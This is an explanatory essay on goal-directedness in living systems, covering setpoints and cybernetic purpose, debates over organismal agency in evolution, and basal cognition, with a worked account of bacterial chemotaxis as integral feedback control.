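# Goal-directedness in cells, tissues and organisms: organismal agency, basal cognition and the search for goals in AI

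## What it means for a living thing to have a goal

Goal-directedness is the tendency of a system to reach or keep a certain state despite disturbances. It is common in living things. Salmon return to the stream where they hatched, the human body stays near 37 °C in winter and summer, and tadpoles turn into frogs in very different ponds. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how to interpret such facts. Some hold that organisms, and perhaps the cells and tissues inside them, literally pursue goals, and that biology is incomplete if it leaves this out. Others hold that natural selection and physical mechanisms explain the same facts, and that talk of goals adds only a metaphor. Much of the disagreement is about what the word "goal" means, so this section starts by comparing a ball, a thermostat and a salamander's leg, which all end up in a particular state.

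### A ball, a thermostat and a leg

A ball released anywhere on the inside of a bowl rolls back and forth until it comes to rest at the bottom. The bottom is the ball's end state, which means only that the motion stops there. It is also an attractor, a state that a system moves towards from many starting points. Attractors belong to a state space, in which each point represents one complete condition of the system. For the ball, each point gives its position and velocity. For a room described only by its temperature, the state space is a line, and a room that warms from 15 °C to 20 °C moves along it. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, use this idea to treat a heated house, a swimming bacterium and a person working through a problem as cases of movement towards a goal.

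A thermostat also brings its system to one value, but it measures the temperature with a sensor and compares the reading with a stored value, the setpoint. The difference between the two, called the error, switches the heater on or off. Engineers call this arrangement negative feedback because the result of the system's action comes back as a signal that opposes the error. Turning the dial changes the setpoint, and the same sensor and heater then hold the room at a different temperature. The ball has nothing like the dial, so one has to bend the bowl to make the ball settle elsewhere.

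A quantity can hold steady, or a movement can stop, without a setpoint. Woodlice run about until the air around them is almost saturated with water, and *Permutation Entropy as a Universal Disorder Criterion* likens them to a central heating system. But a woodlouse might simply tend to run when the air is dry. It is also unclear whether human body weight has a setpoint. In *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018) describe a setpoint model, in which signals from fat tissue reach a control centre in the brain that corrects deviations, and a rival "settling point" model, which needs no feedback control. In the rival model, weight settles like the level of a lake, where inflow and outflow happen to balance. They report no consensus between the models. Haemoglobin levels vary little within one person, and physiologists have usually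 credited them with a setpoint too, but *Population data provide evidence against the presence of a set point* disputes this.

A salamander that loses a leg grows a new one. Cells at the stump multiply, the outgrowth forms the missing bones, muscles and toes, and the rapid growth stops when the leg has about the right size and shape for the animal. The end state here is a shape, so each point in the state space is a possible body shape. Biologists call this space a morphospace, and its axes might be the lengths of the bones or the number of toes. Regrowth is a path through morphospace that ends in the same small region whether the animal lost its foot or the whole leg.

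Nobody can tell from the outside whether the leg resembles the ball or the thermostat. The cells may follow local rules, with growth stopping where those rules lead to no further change, or the tissue may hold a physical record of the finished leg and stop growing when the mismatch is small. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, and others describe the final shape, or "target morphology", as a stored goal. Experiments on salamanders and flatworms provide evidence about whether they are right. On a minimal definition, a goal is an end state that a system's own activity tends to bring about or maintain, and that helps explain the activity. Researchers disagree about how much more a goal requires.

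### Purpose as error correction

Scientists long distrusted purpose, chiefly because it seemed to need a cause in the future. If a tadpole changes in order to become a frog, then a frog that does not yet exist seems to be shaping the tadpole. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed a way to avoid this problem. The paper grew out of war work by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, who had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the present state and a desired one. Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist who, according to the 2020 review *Homeostasis*, had worked closely with Walter Cannon, who coined the term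 "homeostasis" for the body's upkeep of steady internal conditions.

In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour, which they defined as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, so the motion of a thrown stone is not active. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition. The behaviour of a torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful. A clock's is not, because its hands approach no final condition, even though people built it for a purpose. Purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time. A snake striking at a frog sees it beforehand, but the strike is over too quickly for the snake's eyes to correct it. The torpedo receives signals all the way to the ship, and its error at each moment steers it. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved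 the word "teleological" for behaviour that is continuously controlled by error.

Purpose in this sense doesn't require a future event to cause a present one, because the error that moves the rudder is a present fact about the torpedo and the ship. The same idea suggested an explanation for a tremor in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand shakes more and more widely as it nears the mouth. In a machine whose feedback overcorrects, each swing past the target similarly sets off a larger swing back. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Wiener later named the field cybernetics, from the Greek for a steersman.

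Feedback from the goal cannot explain every case of goal-directed behaviour, however, because no signal can come from a goal that does not exist. A salmon may swim for home although its stream has dried up, and people have searched for the Holy Grail. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, takes such cases as a reason to look inside the system for whatever directs it. A thermostat shows how this could work. In a house with every window open, the room may never reach 20 °C, but the heater still runs because of the setpoint stored in the thermostat.

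### Persistence and plasticity

The philosopher Ernest Nagel used two features of behaviour, persistence and plasticity, to recognise goal-directedness, and the biologist Daniel McShea has since turned them into measurements. Persistence is the return to a course towards an end after a disturbance. In Lee and McShea's example, the noise of passing whales draws a homing torpedo aside, and it turns back towards the ship when the whales have gone. Plasticity is the ability to reach the same end from different starting points, as when a bacterium finds the sugar in the middle of a dish whether it starts at the rim or near the centre.

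Lee and McShea measure persistence by how much more likely than chance an entity is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. They measure plasticity by how much longer its path becomes as the starting point moves farther away, compared with the straight line of a perfect pursuer. The comparison matters because even something wandering at random on an open surface will eventually reach the goal, so arrival alone is weak evidence of goal-directedness. They applied both measures to *E. coli* bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient. Persistence and plasticity turned out to be partly independent, and Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and may be two or more properties instead of one. They set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed. This is prudent, since a ball in a bowl shows both features, and William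 James's mark of mind, reaching a fixed end by varying means, requires more.

"Plasticity" has a second meaning in biology, which can cause confusion. Phenotypic plasticity is the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits in different environments. For example, genetically identical water fleas grow protective spines in water that smells of predators but not in safe water. This is nearly the reverse of McShea's plasticity, in which many starting points lead to the same end.

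### Goals, functions and two words for purpose

A goal is also different from a function. A trait's function is what the trait is for, which on the standard account is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Traits of every sort can have functions, but only processes and behaviours can have goals. Okasha remarks that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. We can also attribute a behaviour's goal to the whole animal (the swallow's goal in flying south is to reach warmth), whereas we often can't do this with a part's function.

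When a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two usually coincide, but they can differ. Freshwater plankton rise and sink over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them constant, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha keeps this distinction but says the benefit is more likely escape from predators. The plankton respond to light, but selection favoured the response because of a benefit that goes along with light. An experimenter could therefore discover the goal by varying the light with artificial lamps, without learning the function.

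Teleology means actually having a purpose, while teleonomy means behaving, through natural causes, as if one had a purpose. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, call this distinction a commonplace. Many biologists who say that bacteria seek nutrients would add, if asked, that they mean it teleonomically. Older uses of the word vary. Colin Pittendrigh introduced "teleonomy" in 1958 to separate the goal-directedness of organisms from the discredited idea that evolution itself follows a plan. Ernst Mayr then used it for processes with real goals, provided that an evolved program encoded them, and called motion that natural laws alone produce "teleomatic". *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* (2017) does without the word, on the ground that physiological tests can show whether an organism has goals. Readers therefore have to check whether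 a writer uses "teleonomy" to deny that an organism has a goal or to explain how it has one.

### Three claims that people run together

Writers on goals in biology often slide from one of the following claims to another. Applied to the salamander's leg, they are:

1. The leg regrows as if it had a goal.
2. It is useful to describe the regrowth by a goal, because the description helps biologists to predict, explain or control it.
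3. The goal is a real cause inside the animal: some physical state specifies the finished leg, and growth depends on that state.

Observation can settle whether a system behaves as if it had a goal, and it has largely shown that the leg does. But this is a weak claim, because it is also true of the ball. Crediting the ball with a goal adds nothing when mechanics already predicts where it will go.

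Whether it is useful to explain behaviour by goals depends on what one wants to explain. Bourrat and Barron grant that such explanations are shorter than step-by-step accounts, need less computation and can suggest hypotheses, but warn that they can also leave out critical details and point to wrong conclusions. Okasha illustrates the benefit with worker honeybees, which eat the eggs of other workers. Saying that they want the queen's offspring reared instead conveys the evolutionary explanation well, although the bees are responding to hormones and don't want anything. He illustrates the risk with *Portia* spiders, which take detours around obstacles to reach their prey. Experiments showed that the spiders steer by a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision, which biologists would have missed if they had settled for the apparent explanation that the spiders plan their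 route.

Evidence that a goal is a real cause has to come from inside the system. This evidence is easy to get for a thermostat, because one can find the setpoint and change it. Okasha thinks that a living thing's behaviour alone is far from enough to determine its goal. Even human purposes do not always involve persistence and plasticity, because people forget their goals, change them or give up. If goal-directed processes have anything in common, he argues, the best candidate is an inner representation of the end state that helps to produce the process. Without such a representation, a growing tadpole, a regrowing leg and a homing salmon may share little except their effect on human observers, who from an early age tend to see purpose where there is none. He leaves open whether developing tissues contain such representations, and it is hard to see how anyone could settle that by reasoning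 alone.

A real setpoint also doesn't show that the goal is the system's own, because a person chose the temperature that the house's thermostat maintains. Bourrat and Barron first ask whether a thing is even a candidate for having goals. Their test is whether it could maintain itself and reproduce if it were moved elsewhere in its normal surroundings. Bacteria pass, as do most whole organisms and many insect colonies. A single human gene fails. Tissues and organs generally fail too, because they survive a move only if someone reconnects them. By this test, the salamander is a candidate but its leg probably is not, which is a problem for the view that the leg has a goal of its own.

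The camps in this dispute make different claims about different systems. Defenders of organismal agency hold that whole organisms can pursue their own goals and that evolutionary theory must take this into account. On this side, the John Templeton Foundation (2023) argues that agency is real and not just apparent, but concedes that it has no agreed definition. The basal cognition research programme studies perception, memory, learning and decision-making in organisms and cells without brains. Levin's Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME) ascribes agency to a system when tools built for agents work well for predicting and controlling it. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) defend an approach of this kind on the grounds that it is testable and leads to discoveries. Critics reply that natural selection and mechanism already explain what the other camps describe, and that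 the word "agency" implies a psychology for which there is no evidence.

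## Organisms as agents in evolution

The philosopher Denis Walsh makes the fullest case for organismal agency in his book *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015). Most evolutionary biologists of the last century explained adaptation through populations and their genes, with mutations arising at random and natural selection spreading the useful ones. Walsh puts the organism at the centre instead. *Forces, friction and fractionation* (Buskell and Currie, 2017), a critical review of the book, summarises his position as the claim that the living world is fundamentally about organisms, and that organisms are purposive by nature.

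Walsh separates object theories, which explain a thing's behavior by laws external to it, from agent theories, which explain it by the thing's own purposes. Ball's survey for the John Templeton Foundation, *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (2023), illustrates the difference by imagining a cannonball and a pigeon dropped from the Tower of Pisa. Newton's laws predict the cannonball's whole path. The pigeon obeys the same laws, but anyone who expects it to fly off before it hits the ground is relying on more than those laws.

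### Why a goal can explain the means

Walsh's argument rests on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, restates it with a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left or right, the cheetah would have turned the same way. Nerves and muscles produce each turn differently, but throughout the chase the cheetah does whatever is needed to catch the gazelle.

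More generally, suppose that a system S does M in order to reach a goal G. Two counterfactuals then hold, other things being equal:

1. If reaching G had required some other action, S would have done that instead of M.
2. If S had had some other goal, S would have done what that goal required.

Both can be tested by experiment. An experimenter can change the circumstances while keeping the goal fixed and see whether the means change to suit, or change the goal while keeping the circumstances fixed (for instance, by feeding the cheetah first). Walsh takes from Aristotle the idea that the means are "hypothetically necessary", which is to say that, given the goal, they have to occur or at least be good enough. A goal is therefore also a standard for judging the means. Unlike a falling stone, a cheetah can make a mistake, such as turning right when the gazelle goes left.

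Walsh offers this as a complement to mechanistic explanation. In a passage quoted in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* (Cuciniello, 2026), he holds that some events need two explanations, one in terms of the mechanisms that cause them and one in terms of the purposes they serve. Fulda argues that the mechanistic explanation isn't enough, using the example of a bacterium swimming towards glucose. The bacterium's chemistry explains how the movement came about, but not why a different response would have taken over if this one had failed.

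This answer seems too quick, because a complete enough account of the chemistry would also imply what the bacterium does in other conditions. But it would not show what the bacterium has in common with the cheetah, or with a white blood cell that chases bacteria through the blood. The three share very little machinery, but the same pattern of counterfactuals holds for all of them. Fulda compares agency with viscosity. Honey, water and milk consist of different molecules, but physicists can describe how all three flow without tracking individual molecules. This is the better argument for treating goals as real, although physicists have equations for viscosity and Fulda offers none for agency.

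### Three gaps in the gene-centred account

In 2022 Walsh and the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek argued that gene-centred biology leaves gaps that a theory of agency could help to fill. As Ball quotes them, they define agency as a system's capacity to "participate in its own persistence, maintenance and function" by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it meets. This capacity does not require a mind. On the ecological view of agency, which Fulda attributes to all three and shares, a goal is nothing more than an end state that a system tends to reach and keep across a range of conditions by adjusting its responses to what it encounters.

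One gap concerns how phenotypes, the observable traits of organisms, are determined. Gene-centred biologists describe the environment's influence with a norm of reaction, which is the range of phenotypes that one genotype produces across a range of environments. *Epigenetic Mechanisms Underlying Developmental Plasticity in Horned Beetles* contrasts this with a broader view in which phenotypes emerge from developmental processes, and genes are one important contributor among several. A norm of reaction shows which trait goes with which environment, but it doesn't explain how the organism produces the trait or why the trait so often suits the environment.

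Parents pass on more than DNA. Depending on the species, offspring may also receive microbes, chemical marks that affect which genes are active, a nest or a burrow. A model that tracks only gene frequencies leaves these out, even when they affect how the next generation develops.

Selection also leaves a gap in explaining where new traits come from, since it can spread a trait only once it exists. In *The Plausibility of Life*, the biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart ask how small, random genetic changes can become complex and useful innovations. According to *Beyond the Gene*, their answer is that the core processes of organisms are only loosely linked, which leaves development free to accommodate change. For example, a mutation that lengthens a leg bone does not require matching mutations in muscles, nerves and blood vessels, because these grow to fit the bone.

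Gene-centred biologists accept nearly all of these facts, and would call the gaps unfinished work for geneticists and developmental biologists. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) go further and call the agency perspective theoretically unsound. But *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* points out that biologists who deny that organisms have purposes sometimes attribute purposes to genes, as in the phrase "selfish gene", and excuse this as a metaphor.

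### Dung beetles and a two-legged goat

Moczek studies horned dung beetles. In a typical species, the mother digs a tunnel, packs dung into a ball and lays an egg in it. The larva feeds on the ball until it becomes an adult. A male that eats well as a larva grows large and has long horns, which he uses to fight other males for access to females. A male that eats poorly, even a brother of a large one, stays small and almost hornless, and mates by sneaking past the fighters.

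On a gene-centred account, the horns depend on an evolved switch. Larvae that pass a certain size grow horns, and selection has set the threshold near the size at which males begin to gain more offspring by fighting than by sneaking. This account predicts that brothers given different amounts of dung will differ in their horns, and that the threshold will evolve upwards where only very large males win fights. So far, this explanation has required no mention of goals.

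The agency account adds a question about where the larva's conditions come from. The mother chose the dung, and beside the egg she left a pellet of her own droppings, which supplies the larva with microbes from her gut. As the larva feeds, it works over the inside of the dung ball and spreads these microbes through it. So the mother and larva both help to make the environment in the beetle's norm of reaction. Biologists call this developmental niche construction. *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction* argues that it helps to explain the origin of traits, because it introduces new resources for development from outside the genes.

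This suggests experiments that someone who considers only genes and food supply might never try. One could give genetically similar larvae the same amount of dung, remove the pellet or undo the larva's work on the ball, and see whether size and horns change. Any effect would bear on how phenotypes are determined and on inheritance, since the pellet passes from mother to offspring. However, a gene-centred biologist can accept the result and reply that the mother's pellet and the larva's habits are products of selection. The beetles are therefore better evidence that agency is a useful guide to research than that selection can't explain it.

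A harder case is a goat that loses its front legs and comes to walk on its hind legs. *The intellectual vacuity of attributing “agency” and “purpose” to organisms* (2024), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, grants that this can happen, with changes to the goat's bones, tendons and muscles, and explains it as evolved plasticity. On its account, injuries may have been common in the past, and animals whose genes let their development compensate left more offspring.

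That could well explain why goats can cope with injury in general. It can't fully explain the two-legged body, because goats have no line of two-legged ancestors in which selection could have shaped its details. Those details had to come from the individual goat's development and practice. Cuciniello describes two norms for judging the result. A two-legged goat is defective if the norm is the body that selection produced, but on a par with other goats if the norm is viability, because its parts support the body it has. Defenders of agency prefer the viability norm because it gives the goat a goal that no ancestor's exact solution could specify.

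### When behaviour changes selection

Organisms can also affect evolution by changing which traits selection favours. Suppose some birds of a forest species begin to feed on the seashore. Longer legs made no difference in the trees but help in shallow water, so selection now favours them. When a change in habit leads to a change in genes in this way, biologists call it behavioural drive.

In the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896, what animals learn influences how their population evolves. If a new predator arrives, for example, the animals that can learn to avoid it survive, and the population lasts long enough to evolve. Some survivors happen to inherit a tendency to learn faster or to be wary from birth. They make fewer dangerous mistakes and leave more offspring, so after many generations, avoiding the predator may require little learning. Learning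 keeps the population alive and determines which genetic variants are useful, but nothing an animal learns enters its genes.

In niche construction, organisms alter their environment. A beaver's dam makes a pond that its young inherit, and selection then favours traits that work well in ponds. Dairy farming had a similar effect in humans, because an inherited ability to digest milk in adulthood became valuable where people kept cattle.

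These loops can be described without the word "agency". A storm that carries birds to an island also changes the selection on their beaks, and nobody would call that an act of the birds. Defenders of the word use it to explain why the changes organisms make for themselves tend to suit them, whereas changes caused by a storm may not. They mean less by it than critics often fear. According to Niche Construction's *The agency of organisms*, the term doesn't imply conscious intention, a vital force, a rejection of mechanistic explanation or a desire to evolve.

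But it is doubtful that "agency" explains the good fit either. *The Semiosis of "Side Effects" in Genetic Interventions* sets out the difficulty. Building a niche takes energy, so it should happen only where it is likely to benefit the organism. Where selection has already shaped the building behaviour, as with a beaver's dam, that explains the benefit. But niche construction theorists insist that much of this behaviour is new and not laid down in advance. To explain why new behaviour isn't blind, they call organisms purposive, but they identify those purposes as survival and reproduction, which brings them back to adaptation by selection. This leaves unexplained how an animal finds behaviour that is both new and useful. In many animals, part of the explanation must be learning by trial and error, and "learning" is a more informative word for that than "agency".

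Walsh argues for a larger revision, in which natural selection is no longer a force that acts on populations. In the review *D. M. Walsh's Organisms, Agency, and Evolution*, Dupré explains that Walsh regards selection as the sum of all the births, deaths and reproductions of individuals, much as the pressure of a gas is nothing beyond the impacts of its molecules. On this view, what organisms do drives evolution, and "selection" is the name for the total. Dupré adds that the total may still be predictable and may still explain things. For example, it is correct to say that a tank burst because the pressure was too high, even though all the force came from the impacts of molecules.

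### What makes a goal the organism's own

A thermostat satisfies Walsh's counterfactuals, because the heater would have run for longer if someone had opened a window. But keeping the room at a set temperature is the householder's goal, so defenders of agency need to explain what makes an organism's goals its own. In 2015, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio gave an explanation known as the organisational approach, according to which goals come from self-maintenance.

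Moreno and Mossio's basic unit is the constraint, a part that channels some process without being used up by it over the time in question. A blood vessel, for example, channels the flow of blood. In a living body, constraints depend on one another. The heart needs the oxygen that the lungs take in, and the lungs need the blood that the heart pumps. A set of constraints has "closure" when each one depends on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends on it. Such a system keeps producing the conditions for its own existence, and Moreno and Mossio identify its goal with maintaining that organisation. A thermostat does not meet this condition, because warming a room does not help build or repair the thermostat.

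Fulda objects that this ties goals too closely to survival. An animal can have the goal of eating a particular insect and still survive if the insect gets away. A body can also work badly for years and still exist, which is hard to describe if existence is its only standard. Finally, Walsh argues that an activity is a means to a goal because of what the system would have done instead in different circumstances, and knowing that the activity keeps the system going does not tell us that.

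The ecological view that Fulda shares with Walsh starts from how organisms behave in their surroundings. It defines three terms together: a goal is what the organism tends to attain, its repertoire is the range of responses available to it, and an affordance is anything about its situation that helps or hinders it in using those responses. Glucose, for example, affords nourishment only to an organism that can feed on it. Fulda admits that these definitions are circular and that they don't sharply separate agents from everything else. He proposes using the ecological view to define agency and the organisational approach to explain how living bodies physically achieve it.

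Neither approach easily explains where an organism's particular goals come from, and Cuciniello raises this as an objection to the organisational approach. The simple form of that approach works for physiology. When a person loses a kidney, the other one grows and takes over its work, which preserves the body's organisation. This form works less well for a tadpole, which dismantles its gills and tail and so can hardly be maintaining its existing organisation.

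Newer versions of the approach therefore give regulation a larger role. In these versions, control systems inside the organism set its goals by switching it from one way of maintaining itself to another. But these systems have to be partly independent of the processes they regulate, so the body's present state doesn't determine what they should aim for. Some supporters answer that the control systems evolved. Cuciniello replies that natural selection would then have set the goals and the organism would merely be carrying them out, as critics of agency have said all along.

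Cuciniello tentatively suggests avoiding this problem by treating the whole lineage as the self-determining system. Each organism inherits its goals, but earlier organisms helped to shape them through the selection they brought on themselves. The organisational approach would then depend on niche construction and behavioural drive, and on showing that organisms steer those processes in some way that the storm-blown birds don't. The ecological view has no better answer. Fulda assumes from the start that having a purpose is separate from having evolved to serve one, so the question doesn't arise.

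### Is agency another name for plasticity?

Samir Okasha raises a simpler doubt in *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, an interview on the Big Biology podcast. He asks whether "agency" refers to anything that biologists had not already named, and distinguishes four meanings of "agent". A minimal agent does something, as a rat does when it moves its own paw but not when a scientist moves the paw for it. An intelligent agent, as researchers in artificial intelligence use the term, senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour accordingly. A rational agent, in economics, makes consistent choices. An intentional agent has a mental representation of what it is trying to achieve.

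The hosts of the podcast suggested that any complex system is an agent if it takes in information, processes it and makes a decision. Their example was *E. coli*, which makes the machinery for digesting lactose only in some conditions. Okasha replied that this is the sense of "agent" used in artificial intelligence, and asked whether it means anything more than "behavioral plasticity". The hosts put the same question in terms of phenotypic plasticity, which biologists have long studied without calling it agency. Horned beetles are a standard example.

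Defenders can reply that plasticity is a wider category than agency. A plant stunted by poor soil shows phenotypic plasticity, since the same genotype would have grown taller elsewhere, but stunting need not benefit the plant. Fulda treats plasticity as one of several capacities through which organisms direct their development towards beneficial outcomes, and reserves "agency" for this directing of development. The distinction is real, but biologists already mark it with the term "adaptive plasticity", so it doesn't fully answer Okasha.

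The two-legged goat suggests a stronger reply. "Adaptive plasticity" usually refers to responses that selection has shaped for conditions a lineage has often met. If organisms also produce workable responses to conditions their ancestors never met, we can't predict those responses from a list of evolved ones, but we might predict them from what the organism needs to achieve. Coyne could also explain this by crediting goats with a general capacity to find ways of coping, but then he and the defenders of agency would agree on nearly everything except what to call that capacity.

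Okasha's test is whether a description is scientifically useful. He thinks there is no need to say that a plant grows towards the light because it wants more sun, since biologists understand fairly well how light makes it bend. By that standard, the case for agency is strongest where the mechanism is still unknown or the circumstances are new, and it should weaken as biologists work out the mechanism. Walsh and Fulda would reject this last conclusion, because they think the goal explains something even when the mechanism is fully known. Ball, who sides with them, concedes in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that it would be bold to claim that neither mechanisms nor selection can explain agency, and that the claim should have to meet a high standard of proof.

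## Basal cognition in single cells

Walsh and Fulda credit a swimming bacterium with a goal because of what it would have done in other circumstances, without asking what it senses or remembers. Researchers in the basal cognition programme do study what cells sense and remember, and they hold that even single cells have simple forms of the cognitive capacities of animals. If they are right, biologists could look for a cell's goals in what the cell stores and compares, instead of inferring them from behaviour alone.

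The basal cognition programme got its name at a workshop in Austria in 2018. "Basal" refers to the organisms, which include bacteria, amoebae, plants and the simplest animals. *Reframing cognition* (Lyon, Keijzer and colleagues, 2021), which Michael Levin co-wrote, set out the programme's aims. Much of the work it draws on is far older. *Basal cognition* (Lyon and Cheng, 2023) traces this work back to Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who in 1683 described tiny creatures moving in the plaque from his own teeth. Lyon and Cheng call the programme a method, not a kind of cognition. Researchers study a capacity in the simplest organism that seems to have it, extract principles, and test them on more complex organisms.

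### What the programme claims

Lyon and Cheng define cognition as the sensory and other information-processing mechanisms that an organism has for "becoming familiar with, valuing, and interacting productively with features of its environment". These mechanisms serve the organism's basic needs to survive, grow and reproduce. Lyon, Keijzer and colleagues divide cognition into a toolkit of capacities that researchers can study more or less separately, including perception, memory, learning, decision-making, communication and valence (treating something as good or bad for oneself). Calling these capacities cognition does not imply consciousness. Baluška and Levin (2016) say explicitly in *On Having No Head* that they do not mean self-awareness or anything like human thought.

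One argument that these capacities came before neurons is that organisms without brains have uses for them too. In *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould research, Reid (2023) argues that these organisms also face danger and change, and would gain from detecting food and threats and remembering where they had met them. A second argument is that much of the machinery is older than nervous systems. Evolution tends to keep components that work, and Baluška and Levin point out that ion channels, electrical synapses and neurotransmitter molecules all existed before nervous systems did. On their view, neurons took over signalling methods that cells already used and made them faster. Electrical signals are useful even within a single cell. According to Lyon and Cheng, a chemical would take about 40 seconds to diffuse from one end of the pond-dwelling cell *Paramecium* to the other,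 which is far too slow to coordinate its movements.

This makes it likely that brains consist largely of old parts, but it doesn't tell us what those parts did before there were brains. Feathers, for example, are now used for flight but evolved before it. Another difficulty is that Lyon and Cheng accept that all living things satisfy the definition of cognition, since nothing can stay alive without using some information about its surroundings. "Bacteria have cognition" is then true by definition, so no experiment could show it to be false. The experiments can still show which of the listed capacities a particular cell has and how it comes to have them.

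### How a bacterium finds food

Biologists understand bacterial chemotaxis, movement guided by chemicals, better than any other behaviour on the programme's list. *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a new, random direction. It cannot steer, but it tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so runs towards the source last longer than runs away from it. Over many runs, the cell drifts towards the source.

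The mechanism has a fast part and a slow part, which Barkai and Leibler (1997) describe in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*. The steps of the fast part are these:

1. Receptors that bind the attractant form a complex with an enzyme called CheA. Each complex flips between an active and an inactive state.
2. In an active complex, CheA attaches a phosphate group to a small protein, CheY.
3. CheY with its phosphate binds to the motors that turn the cell's flagella and makes the cell tumble.
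4. Attractant that binds to a receptor makes its complex less likely to be active, so the cell tumbles less.

The slow part is methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors. The enzyme CheR adds the tags and the enzyme CheB removes them. A tagged complex is more likely to be active. When the attractant concentration jumps, activity drops almost at once, then climbs back over some minutes as the receptors gain tags. This delay gives the cell a short-term memory, because methylation still reflects the concentration a little earlier while binding reflects the current one. The complex's activity depends on the difference between the two.

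Once the cell has adapted, it tumbles as often in a strong uniform solution as in a weak one. Adaptation keeps its receptors from saturating and, according to *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*, makes the cell respond to proportional changes. A rise from 100 units to 110 has roughly the same effect as a rise from 10 to 11.

A short equation describes the adaptation. Let *m* be the level of methylation, *A* the activity of the receptors, A0 the activity at which the cell settles, and *k* a positive constant that sets the speed:

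dm/dt = k(A0 − A)

The left side is the rate at which methylation changes. If activity is below A0, the right side is positive, so the receptors gain tags and activity rises. If activity is above A0, the receptors lose tags and activity falls. Methylation stops changing only when *A* equals A0. The attractant concentration does not appear in the equation, so it affects only how many tags the receptors need to reach A0, not the activity at which the cell settles.

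Suppose, as a simple case, that activity rises in proportion to methylation and falls in proportion to the attractant concentration *L*, so that *A* = *am* − *bL* plus a constant. If *L* suddenly increases by an amount *D* and then stays constant, activity falls by *bD* and then returns exponentially to *A*0 at the rate *ak*. Once it has returned, methylation is higher than before by *bD*/*a*, so the cell retains a record of the change in its methylation level but not in its activity.

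Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, identified this arrangement as integral feedback control, which engineers use deliberately. Methylation equals its starting level plus *k* times the sum, or integral, of all the errors since then. Simpler controllers respond only to the present error. A heater whose output is proportional to the error, for example, will settle slightly below the target on a cold day, because it would produce no heat if the error were zero. An integral controller can keep up its output when the error is zero, because the output also depends on past errors.

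Barkai and Leibler showed how two enzymes could produce such an integral. In the simplest version of their model, CheR works at full capacity and adds tags at a constant rate, V_R. CheB removes tags only from active complexes, so its rate depends on activity:

dm/dt = V_R − V_B × A/(K + A)

Here V_B is CheB's maximum rate, and K is the activity at which it reaches half that rate. Setting the right side to zero gives A0 = K × V_R/(V_B − V_R), provided V_B is larger than V_R. Close to A0, the curve is nearly straight, so the equation reduces to the shorter one above.

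A0 depends on the rates of two opposed enzymes, so no molecule in the cell stores its value. It still behaves as a setpoint. If the cell makes more CheR, activity settles at a higher value, and the same machinery then returns it to that value when the attractant concentration changes, just as a thermostat holds a new temperature after its dial is turned.

Earlier models had also produced adaptation, but only if the reaction rates had exactly the right values. Barkai and Leibler took a model cell that adapted perfectly and randomly altered all its biochemical parameters by a factor of two. More than 80 per cent of the altered models still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation, but their adaptation times varied considerably. Alon, Surette and colleagues tested this in living *E. coli* by changing the amounts of the proteins. Adaptation remained precise, while the adaptation time and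 the steady level of activity varied strongly, as the model had predicted.

Chemotaxis is therefore good evidence that a single cell can sense, remember briefly and act on a comparison. But the feedback holds receptor activity steady, and this activity is the same in a rich uniform broth as in a poor one. Nothing in the mechanism specifies being near food. The cell climbs towards food only because its feedback is slow. If methylation adjusted instantly, activity would never leave A0 and the cell would tumble at the same rate in every direction. The cell can also regulate its receptor activity without achieving what an observer would call its goal, reaching food, since bacteria also swim towards attractants that they cannot use.

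### A cell that changes tactics

*Stentor roeselii* is a trumpet-shaped single cell that lives in fresh water. It anchors itself by its narrow end and sweeps food into the wide end with cilia, which are tiny beating hairs. In 1902 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings directed a stream of carmine, a red powder, at the cell. It might first bend aside, then reverse the beat of its cilia, then contract towards its base, and finally let go and swim off. Sims (2023), in *The Principle of Dynamic Holism*, describes each response as protecting the cell better than the one before.

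Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena replicated the 1902 finding in 2019. According to Sims, they replaced the carmine with polystyrene beads in water containing sodium azide, a poison. The replication matters because the original result could easily have depended on one man's particular cultures or his patience.

Of the behaviours in this section, the *Stentor* sequence comes closest to William James's varying means. The cell appears to keep the same end, getting away from the irritant, while switching from one means to another. But the same sequence could occur without the cell trying alternatives. Irritation might build up inside the cell and set off each response at its own threshold, whether or not the previous response helped. Using a poison as the irritant makes this worry more serious, because cells that stay in it longer are also sicker.

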